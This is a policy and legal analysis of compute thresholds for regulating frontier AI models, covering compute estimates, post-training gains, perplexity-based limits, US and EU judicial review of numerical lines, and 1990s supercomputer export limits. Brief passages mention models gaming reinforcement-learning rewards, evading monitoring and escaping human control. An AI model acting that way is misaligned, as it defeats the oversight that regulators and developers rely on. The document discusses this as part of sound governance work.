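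The error also casts doubt on published counts of large models, because most developers keep their training compute secret and researchers have to estimate it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, that it believed exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Far fewer had passed 10^26, though xAI's Grok 3, released that February, probably had. Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26.

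A fixed threshold can therefore miss some models it should cover while including others it shouldn't, so even experts who accept thresholds disagree about whether to raise or lower them. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, while Anthropic wants the threshold in American law lowered to 10^25.

The disclosure is a bigger problem for an international cap, as the LessWrong post pointed out, because inspectors would have to find much smaller facilities if a hidden project could match the leading models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. He estimated that a developer using the best methods of 2026 would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match the first version of Fable.

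### Capability from outside pretraining

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much, and never more than about 14 per cent for the large models they knew of. But when xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, so the EU and the states were right to include later training in their totals.

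Counting the compute used in later training does not fully solve the problem, because that training can add far more capability per operation. The studies that Heim and Koessler cited found that improvements after pretraining could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP could then match one trained with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP without those improvements, a range that includes the state threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason step by step.

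Extra compute at inference, which none of the laws counts, can also substitute for training compute. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that works through a problem at length or tries many answers. But the user has to pay for the extra computation every time, which many criminals can't afford, and cloud companies can see large purchases. The cost and visibility are much less of a restraint on a government or large company that runs the model on its own machines.

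A third route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters on each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

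The base model for DeepSeek's R1 was trained with a third of the compute that the EU threshold specifies, and the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. DeepSeek then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared largely with R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, EU rules allow officials to designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, without changing the threshold. The three state laws contain no similar power, so a distilled model stays outside them however capable it is.

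Distillation is less of a problem for thresholds meant as an early warning. Someone has to build the large model before anyone can copy its abilities, so a threshold that covers the original gives regulators some notice. Transformer defended thresholds as a way to notice dangerous capabilities when they first emerge, but left open how governments should handle those capabilities once they spread to smaller models.

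### Hooker, Newsom and small models

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known academic case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, and that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, soon outperformed. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes and an index that combines several measures of risk.

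Her comparison is less dramatic when measured in training compute instead of parameters. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Meta trained the smaller model on over four times as much data. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama 3 8B about 7.2 × 10^23, a factor of about five. Ball's main example also relies on parameter counts. He noted that a Cohere model beat the original GPT-4 with one-eighteenth of the parameters, but this does not show how much compute either company used.

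Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper lacked nuance about what thresholds are for, since errors are more acceptable in a first filter than in a final judgment. Their reply is effective against her broader conclusion but less so against her point about time, because even a first filter has to catch the models that matter, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the state threshold now misses some of them.

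Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He asked whether the state should regulate by cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

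Some specialised models have shown disturbing capabilities. In 2022 Urbina and colleagues made a drug-discovery model search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. In 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models called Evo to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and several worked in the laboratory. By the 6ND formula, training the Evo models took about 10^23 FLOP or less, a thousandth of the state threshold.

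No plausible threshold for general-purpose models would cover the models in Newsom's examples, and lowering the number to 10^23 operations would cover a great many harmless ones. Heim and Koessler leave the models he cites to other rules. Executive Order 14110 had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and governments can also regulate the laboratories and companies that turn a design into a physical substance. Newsom's examples show that a compute threshold is incomplete, which its defenders accept, but not that the largest general models need no special attention.

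Transformer also argued that if a state ignored compute and judged every model by its actual risks, someone would have to test every model. That would mean thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that nobody suspects of being dangerous, and small companies would struggle most to pay for them.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and build in a way to shut their models down, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile. An expert group that Newsom had convened in the meantime concluded in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold but worked best combined with other measures.

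### Other yardsticks

Any replacement for compute has to meet the same practical demands.

| Measure | Link to dangerous capability | When a developer knows it | How an outsider can check it | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and weaker as methods improve | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud and chip records, though no regulator yet does so independently | Spared while large training runs stay expensive |
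| Capability tests | Closest | Mostly after training | Repeat the tests, with access to the model | Heavily burdened if every model needs testing |
| Revenue or research spending | Very loose | Before training | Company accounts | Spared |
| Pretraining loss (perplexity) | Fairly close for pretraining, but blind to later gains | During pretraining, with a forecast beforehand | Run the model on an agreed text | Spared if the limit is near the frontier |

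Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. For example, a model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP using methods eight times as efficient would count as 10^26 FLOP. This corrects the main flaw of a fixed threshold, but it requires regulators to measure efficiency. Experts' estimates of efficiency differ widely, and developers keep most of the evidence secret.

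Capability tests measure what legislators care about, but they come too late to serve as the first filter. Their results also depend on the tester's skill, because a model may fail a task until someone finds the right instructions or gives it the right tools. A cheaper version ranks models by general ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, with Ball as a co-author) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition never goes out of date, but a developer cannot be sure before training whether it will apply, since that depends partly on what competitors release.

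Money is easy to measure but is a poor measure of danger on its own, so it works better as a second condition. In June Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover rich laboratories without revenue, which the state laws miss. Anthropic added that a threshold based on capabilities might become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

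David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would burden small developers and favour established companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that the figure is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 associated with the leading models. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for its own models. The money conditions also answer much of his concern, because a company would have to be large by one of those measures before the duties applied. But they would also exempt a small firm with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

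### Perplexity and Kaplan's reply

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity and cross each one only once they can better understand and monitor their models. Eight days later, according to UA.News's *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

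Perplexity equals e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is the loss itself. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal code, which is why its figures are lower than those in the scaling example. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

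Loss has one clear advantage over compute as a measure. If better methods let a developer reach the same loss with an eighth of the operations, only the compute figure falls.

But it ignores everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, accepted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool, and objected to using it as the basis for a limit. His figures, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reports them, compare OpenAI's loss with scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities:

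| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests had different set-ups, so small gaps between scores mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for those differences to explain.

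Loss and capability have also moved at different speeds. The blogger thezvi observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period in which Epoch AI found that capabilities grew faster than before. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equal acceleration in measured capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

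Comparing scores between companies is harder still, because they train on different data, divide text into tokens differently and test on different samples. Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems in his post. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the laboratories' scores are not directly comparable. Regulators could require all companies to test on the same secret text, but a developer that obtained the text could train on it and lower its score without improving the model.

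Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model can learn to get reward in ways nobody intended. Current compute thresholds avoid this incentive because they count both kinds of training.

He would test finished models, including whether they can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies and have developers wait before using a new model to build its successor. A regulator would learn far more from these measures than from a count of operations. But they are expensive and intrusive, so a law that adopted them would still need a simple rule for deciding which companies to inspect.

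## How courts review a number chosen without experience

Any simple rule for deciding which companies to inspect will contain an exact number, which will look arbitrary for cases close to it. The state laws exempt a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations from duties that apply to one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. By the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the extra 2 per cent of compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 0.3 per cent, far too little to show up in a test of dangerous skills. The gap is also smaller than the likely error in the count. Erben and colleagues, who studied the EU threshold for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, note that the two usual ways of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two when some details are guesses.

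Every numerical line is somewhat arbitrary, and judges have long accepted that. Justice Holmes wrote in a 1928 dissent that when the law needs a line and logic can't fix its exact position, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Decades of road accidents show roughly where a reasonable speed limit lies, but there is no similar record for training compute. How much the missing record matters in court depends on who chose the number.

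### Numbers in American statutes

American courts are most lenient towards lines that a legislature draws itself. *FCC v. Beach Communications* concerned a 1984 law that required cable companies to get a franchise from the local government, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership or management and used no public right-of-way. Companies that put a satellite dish on one roof and ran wires to neighbouring buildings with different owners had to get a franchise, and they sued. An appeals court could see no reason for the distinction and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supply one. The FCC answered that it knew of none beyond what one of the judges had already suggested, and the court struck the distinction down.

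In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, and no Justice dissented. The Court suggested two possible reasons for the line. The first was that systems with one landlord might be too small to be worth regulating, or their tenants might bargain through the landlord. The second was that, among separately owned buildings, the first company to install a dish could undercut every later rival and become a monopolist. It did not matter whether Congress had thought of either reason, or whether the assumptions behind them were true. The official summary of the decision describes the exact position of such a line as "virtually unreviewable", because legislatures must be free to approach a problem in stages.

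Justice Stevens agreed with the result but complained that this test is "tantamount to no review at all". That description is nearly right. The usual defence of the test is that voters can remove legislators who draw foolish lines, and that a judge has no better way than a legislature to choose between 10^25 and 10^26.

The courts are just as lenient when the number is a proxy. Massachusetts used to make its uniformed state police retire at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a thorough medical examination four months before the state retired him, and nobody disputed that he was fit. In 1976 the Supreme Court upheld the rule anyway, since fitness tends to decline with age and the state could rely on that tendency instead of testing each officer. A legislature may likewise rely on compute instead of testing each model, even if some of the models above its threshold are harmless. (This holds only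 for duties that get rational basis review, so a duty to publish risk assessments may be harder to defend.)

### Numbers in American agency rules

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts set aside agency rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. It also said that agency rules do not get the same presumption of validity as laws passed by Congress. The federal road safety agency had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. It had estimated that the order would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but dropped it because most manufacturers planned to fit automatic belts that drivers could detach and leave detached. All nine Justices held that the agency should have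 explained why it did not simply require airbags.

An agency that set a compute threshold would likewise have to address the obvious alternatives, such as a higher number or a second condition based on revenue, when it issued the rule. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), government lawyers may not defend an agency's decision with reasons they think of later, although *Beach* lets them do so for a statute.

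*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) is more helpful to an agency with little evidence. The FCC had begun to treat a single swear word in a live broadcast as indecent, after years of overlooking isolated ones, and the Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency that changes course must admit the change and give good reasons for it, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The reasons must be more detailed if the agency is contradicting its own earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. Justice Scalia accepted that nobody could run an experiment in which some children hear bad language for years and others hear none, and he distinguished this from an agency's failure to collect data it could readily obtain.

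That distinction matters for compute because nobody can run an experiment on catastrophes, but a regulator can ask developers how much compute their models took and test models on either side of a proposed line. An agency that relied on outsiders' estimates without asking developers would be vulnerable to legal challenge, especially now that Anthropic has shown how wrong those estimates can be.

Judges defer most to scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the disputed number was zero. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. Nobody had yet built a permanent repository, and the Commission admitted that water might enter one after an earthquake, a meteor strike or human digging. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent and gave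 three reasons:

- The Commission used the figure for a limited purpose, licensing individual power plants, and not for choosing how or where to store waste.
- The figure was one entry in a table that overestimated other releases, such as the gases that would escape before workers sealed the repository.
- The Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

The Commission's openness about the uncertainties also helped. An agency could make similar arguments for a compute threshold that only triggers reports and tests, particularly if it set the number cautiously and let developers of harmless models apply for an exemption. The argument about limited purpose would be far harder to make for a cap. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted that an agency's forecasts do not need complete factual support. That case concerned FCC rules that barred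 new combinations of a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same community but broke up only 16 existing ones, which the agency considered the worst cases.

This deference has limits. The FCC barred any cable company from serving more than 30 per cent of the country's subscribers, so that no single company could decide whether a new channel survived. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the figure in 2001 for lack of evidence. The agency adopted 30 per cent again, and in 2009 the court struck it down because the agency had not properly accounted for competition from satellite television. An agency would have the same problem if it reissued a compute threshold at its 2023 level without discussing how much less compute a given capability now needs.

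### What *Loper Bright* changed

For forty years courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, as *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) required. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The decision left in place deference to agencies on facts and policy. The majority also recognised that Congress may give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", and that courts must respect that discretion within its limits.

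The change affects only some disputes over a compute threshold. A judge would decide whether "training" includes generating synthetic data without deferring to the agency, because that question concerns the meaning of the statute. Setting the line at 10^25 or 10^26 is a policy choice, if Congress has left it to the agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court would strictly enforce the ban on lowering the threshold but review a new, higher figure leniently.

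Two decisions from the same period suggest that judges will accept an uncertain number more readily than a missing explanation. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned an 88-mile railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about what an environmental study should cover. But in *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Court voted five to four to suspend an air pollution plan. The Environmental Protection Agency had calculated the plan's emission limits for 23 states and had not explained whether they still made sense after courts removed many of those states from the plan.

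### The benzene limit

The best-known numerical limit that the Supreme Court has rejected was for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high concentrations. In 1978 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Under its policy for carcinogens, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and then set the limit as low as industry could manage.

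Government scientists first chose the figure of 1 ppm for another chemical, vinyl chloride, because it was about the lowest level that simple instruments could detect. They thought it suited benzene too, because a lower limit might have forced employers to remove traces that occur in ordinary air.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck the limit down in 1980 for reasons other than the number's origin. Justice Stevens, writing for four Justices, read the statute as allowing OSHA to act only against significant risks. The agency therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the existing limit of 10 ppm, but it never did. Most of its evidence came from much higher exposures, such as those of Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 ppm. Only one study suggested an increased risk below 10 ppm. It found three leukaemia deaths among 594 chemical workers, against an expected 0.2, but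 drew no conclusion because all three had probably worked with other suspect chemicals. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, that Congress had delegated too much of its power to the agency.

Stevens wrote that the missing finding did not have to be exact, because the requirement was "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it could rely on the best available evidence and did not need to wait for deaths. It could also decide what counted as significant. Stevens said a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying significant, but a one-in-a-billion chance clearly was not. In 1987 OSHA again set the limit at 1 ppm, this time with a numerical estimate of the risk at 10 ppm. The 1 ppm limit still applies.

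If Congress told an agency to regulate AI models that pose a significant risk, the agency could not presume that every large model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise. It would need evidence about models near the threshold, and most of the evidence of harm may come from models far above it, just as most of the evidence on benzene came from exposures far above the proposed limit. Congress could avoid this problem by writing the statute to put the burden of proof on developers. Stevens noted that some statutes on toxic substances require industry to prove that a product is safe.

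The benzene rule also set an "action level" of 0.5 ppm, which nobody challenged. Above it, employers had to measure the air every three months and offer medical examinations twice a year, but did not have to reduce the exposure. Stevens approved of monitoring below the exposure limit, partly because the results would show whether OSHA had set that limit too high. A duty to report training above 10^26 operations works like the action level, and a cap on training works like the exposure limit. A cap would need the kind of evidence OSHA lacked in 1980 long before a reporting duty would.

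### *Pfizer* and the precautionary principle

EU judges review legislation itself for proportionality, so the EU legislature cannot rely on reasons its lawyers invent afterwards. But they also apply the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act on a serious risk before science has settled its extent. The EU's lower court, now called the General Court, set out how the principle works in court in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in September 2002.

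Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. In December 1998 the EU Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned it and three other antibiotics from animal feed. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that related medicines would stop working. The EU's scientific committee had concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had first raised the concern, and that the Danish data did not justify a ban.

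Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) divides the court's reasoning into a scientific stage and a political one. Experts must first assess the risk as thoroughly as the available data allow, and their advice must be excellent, independent and transparent. They don't have to prove that the danger is real, but a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture is not enough. Politicians then decide how much risk society should accept. They may reject their experts' conclusions if they give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. Judges check only whether the institutions made a manifest error, and do not choose between scientific opinions.

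The court upheld the ban. The Council had a new Danish study on live rats, which gave evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The scientific committee had dismissed the study in one sentence, without following its own procedures. But the court found that the institutions knew enough to use the study and did not have to wait for more research or for patients to fall ill.

A developer challenging an AI rule would argue that catastrophe by AI is the kind of hypothetical risk that *Pfizer* excludes. Whether that argument succeeds depends on which risk the rule addresses. Tests of whether models help people plan biological attacks, including the tests that led two companies to add safeguards in 2025, provide some evidence of that risk. There is less evidence that models could escape human control. A rule that covers several risks needs adequate evidence for only one of them,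 as long as that risk is serious enough to justify the rule's burden.

### *Afton* and a number that could not be exact

*Pfizer* concerned a ban, but the EU's highest court later applied the same reasoning to numerical limits in a case about MMT, a manganese compound that refiners add to petrol to raise its octane level. The EU did not restrict MMT until 2009, when a new directive limited it to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. Afton Chemical, a producer, said that the limits had no scientific basis and amounted to a ban.

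The evidence for the limits was poor. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union acknowledged that no public or independent body had assessed the effects of MMT on health. Studies by carmakers and by MMT producers reached opposite conclusions. The Commission's impact assessment had proposed no limit, while a committee of the European Parliament had wanted a complete ban but had not stated its scientific grounds.

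The Court still upheld the limits. It first examined how the legislature had used the evidence. The legislature has broad discretion in a complex and changing technical field, but it must be able to show that it actually exercised that discretion and considered the relevant facts. The Court accepted that the legislature had done so, because Parliament had held a workshop on MMT at which Afton spoke, and both Parliament and the Council pointed to published studies.

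On proportionality, the Court held that the limits were a suitable way to reduce exposure and went no further than necessary, because they were temporary and nobody yet had a reliable method for testing the additive. The directive required the Commission to develop a test method, report by the end of 2012, and revise the limits in light of the results. The Court also weighed the burden on producers against the protection of health, and did not find the limits manifestly disproportionate.

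Afton's last argument was that nothing supported these figures. The Court answered that more precise information about the right level could not exist because the nature of the harm was uncertain. The same uncertainty that had justified acting was thus a reason to accept an imprecise limit. This is the clearest judicial approval of a number chosen without experience.

On its own, the reasoning would excuse almost any number, but other parts of the judgment constrain it, above all the duty to revise the limit. The stakes were also low, since less than 0.1 per cent of fuel sold in the EU contained metallic additives. A company facing large costs might get a more careful hearing.

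Afton also complained of unequal treatment, since other manganese additives had no limit. The Court replied that Afton had not shown that anyone in the EU used them. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP would have a stronger complaint, because people in the EU do use capable models trained with less compute. Whether it would succeed depends on what else the AI Act provides for models below the threshold.

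### How Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act work

The Act's stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

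An annex lists the criteria for designation, which include the size of the training data and the number of users. It also presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. A Joint Research Centre study suggests using the number of people who use a model as a key indicator of systemic risk, according to the CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

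High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the best models, so as those models improve, the presumption becomes wrong for more models each year unless the Commission changes the threshold.

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include an estimate of the compute and the method used to produce it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*). The Commission issued guidelines on these duties in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), and under them a developer may have to notify before training ends (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission may also prescribe how developers calculate and document compute (Act reproduced in Eduverse, *General-purpose AI models*).

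When a developer notifies the Commission about its model, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If these arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the stricter class. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

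The developer bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick, but the Act and the guidelines seem to differ about what it must prove. Article 52 refers to systemic risks, while Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* summarises the guidelines as requiring arguments that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A developer with a very capable but well-protected model could therefore have an argument under the Act that would fail under the guidelines. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* acknowledges that the guidelines are not legally binding, so an EU court could adopt either reading.

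A case about TikTok suggests that the AI Act's presumption will be difficult to rebut. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes thresholds for size and users, and it allows a rebuttal in much the same words as Article 52 of the AI Act. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that its high market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was a challenger to established platforms. In July 2024 the General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of these arguments, and ByteDance appealed. The Digital Markets Act is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because it requires arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

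### Changing the number

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The directive in *Afton* gave the Commission a similar power. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and national governments had asked it to and tens of models were about to exceed it. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August.

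Erben and colleagues propose using the threshold to identify only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it regularly. If training compute kept growing at its recent rate, a review every six months would mean roughly doubling the threshold each time. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models. The effect of leaving it at 10^25 FLOP was very uncertain. Their estimates of how many models would exceed that level ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. They also acknowledge that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

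In 2015 the General Court ruled for Sweden after the Commission missed a deadline for delegated acts on chemicals that disrupt hormones. Forcing the Commission to act under Article 51 would probably be harder, because the article sets no deadline and requires amendments only when they are necessary, which leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

Raising the number could also lead to a lawsuit. *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise* examines cases in which challengers used the principle as a "sword", claiming that a measure protected people too little. Sweden won one such case in 2007, when the General Court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a government could argue that the Commission had exempted dangerous models without assessing them. The Commission's best reply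 would be that it can still designate any of those models individually.

### The same line before three courts

Suppose a developer trains a mediocre model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a rule requires developers to test models above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and guard them against theft. A rival with better methods has built a more capable model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and has no such duties. The developer sues, and its factual claims are correct.

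| | Act of Congress, US court | Agency rule, US court | AI Act, EU court |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government needs | Any conceivable reason, even one its lawyers think of later | The agency's own explanation, and any finding the statute requires | Proof that the legislature considered the evidence available at the time |
| What the developer must show | That no reason could support the line | A gap in the reasoning, or evidence that the agency ignored | That the line is manifestly inappropriate, or goes further than necessary |
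| Effect of more efficient models | Slight, unless the law's factual basis has disappeared | Large, if someone raised the point before the agency decided | Mostly a reason for the Commission to update the number |
| If the developer wins | Congress must pass a new law | The agency can try again with better reasons | The EU institutions must replace the rule |

The developer would almost certainly lose a challenge to an act of Congress, because Congress could have thought that regulators can examine only a few dozen models, or that companies that can pay for so much computing can also afford the tests. Showing that its model is mediocre would not help the developer, just as Murgia's good health did not help him.

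An agency would have to explain why it chose 10^25 when three states had chosen 10^26, and citing the EU's use of 10^25 would not be enough. A better answer would be that new methods have lowered the compute needed for dangerous skills, supported by test results from models above and below the threshold. If the statute required a significant risk, those results would be essential. The agency would also have to answer the developer's point about its rival, at least by explaining why it had no workable way to identify efficient models in advance. With that record, the agency would probably win.

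Like Afton, the developer probably could not challenge the AI Act directly in an EU court. It could instead challenge a Commission decision that rejected its rebuttal, and argue in the same case that Article 51 is invalid. Its best evidence would be the thin record behind the threshold. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment came before the rules on general-purpose models, and negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. Studies from 2025 could not fill that gap, because EU judges normally assess a law on the facts available when the legislature adopted it. But in *Afton*, the court accepted limits that the impact assessment had not proposed either, and the AI Act's preamble calls the threshold an initial one that should change with the technology. In November 2025 the General Court also rejected Amazon's challenge to a comparable threshold in the Digital Services Act, which places extra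 duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

The developer would therefore probably fail to overturn the threshold in the EU, but it might not need to. If its model is far behind the best, it can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate the rival's model. The three American state laws provide neither correction, and rational basis review does not require them to. In the EU, such a rough threshold is proportionate largely because of these corrections, and the argument for it would weaken if the Commission rejected every rebuttal and left the threshold unchanged.

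## Earlier capacity thresholds and how they were revised

The US Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above a certain speed, to stop foreign governments from using American supercomputers to design weapons. Officials spent the 1990s trying to keep that threshold up to date. The rule attached legal duties to a quantity of computation 32 years before Executive Order 14110, though the order can still be called the first to attach them to the training of a model.

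### How officials measured speed

The department rated each computer in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. It began doing so in 1991, according to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors. The rating was "theoretical" because exporters calculated it from the machine's design and did not time it on real work. For a single processor, the core of the calculation was

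TP = R × (1/3 + W/96)

TP is the processor's theoretical performance, R is how many million operations it can do per second, and W is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. With 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations usually need, the bracket equals 1 and every operation counts in full. With 32-bit numbers, each operation counts as two-thirds. For a computer with several processors, the formula added their scores, with a discount for those after the first.

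### A limit that followed the market

The first limit was 195 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) dates it to 1992, while other accounts date it to 1991. From January 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan, while the government essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. Russia, China, India, Pakistan and dozens of others were in "Tier 3", the group of countries where the government feared that buyers might use the machines for weapons.

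| Announced | Licence needed above | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in Tier 3 |
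| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in Tier 3 |
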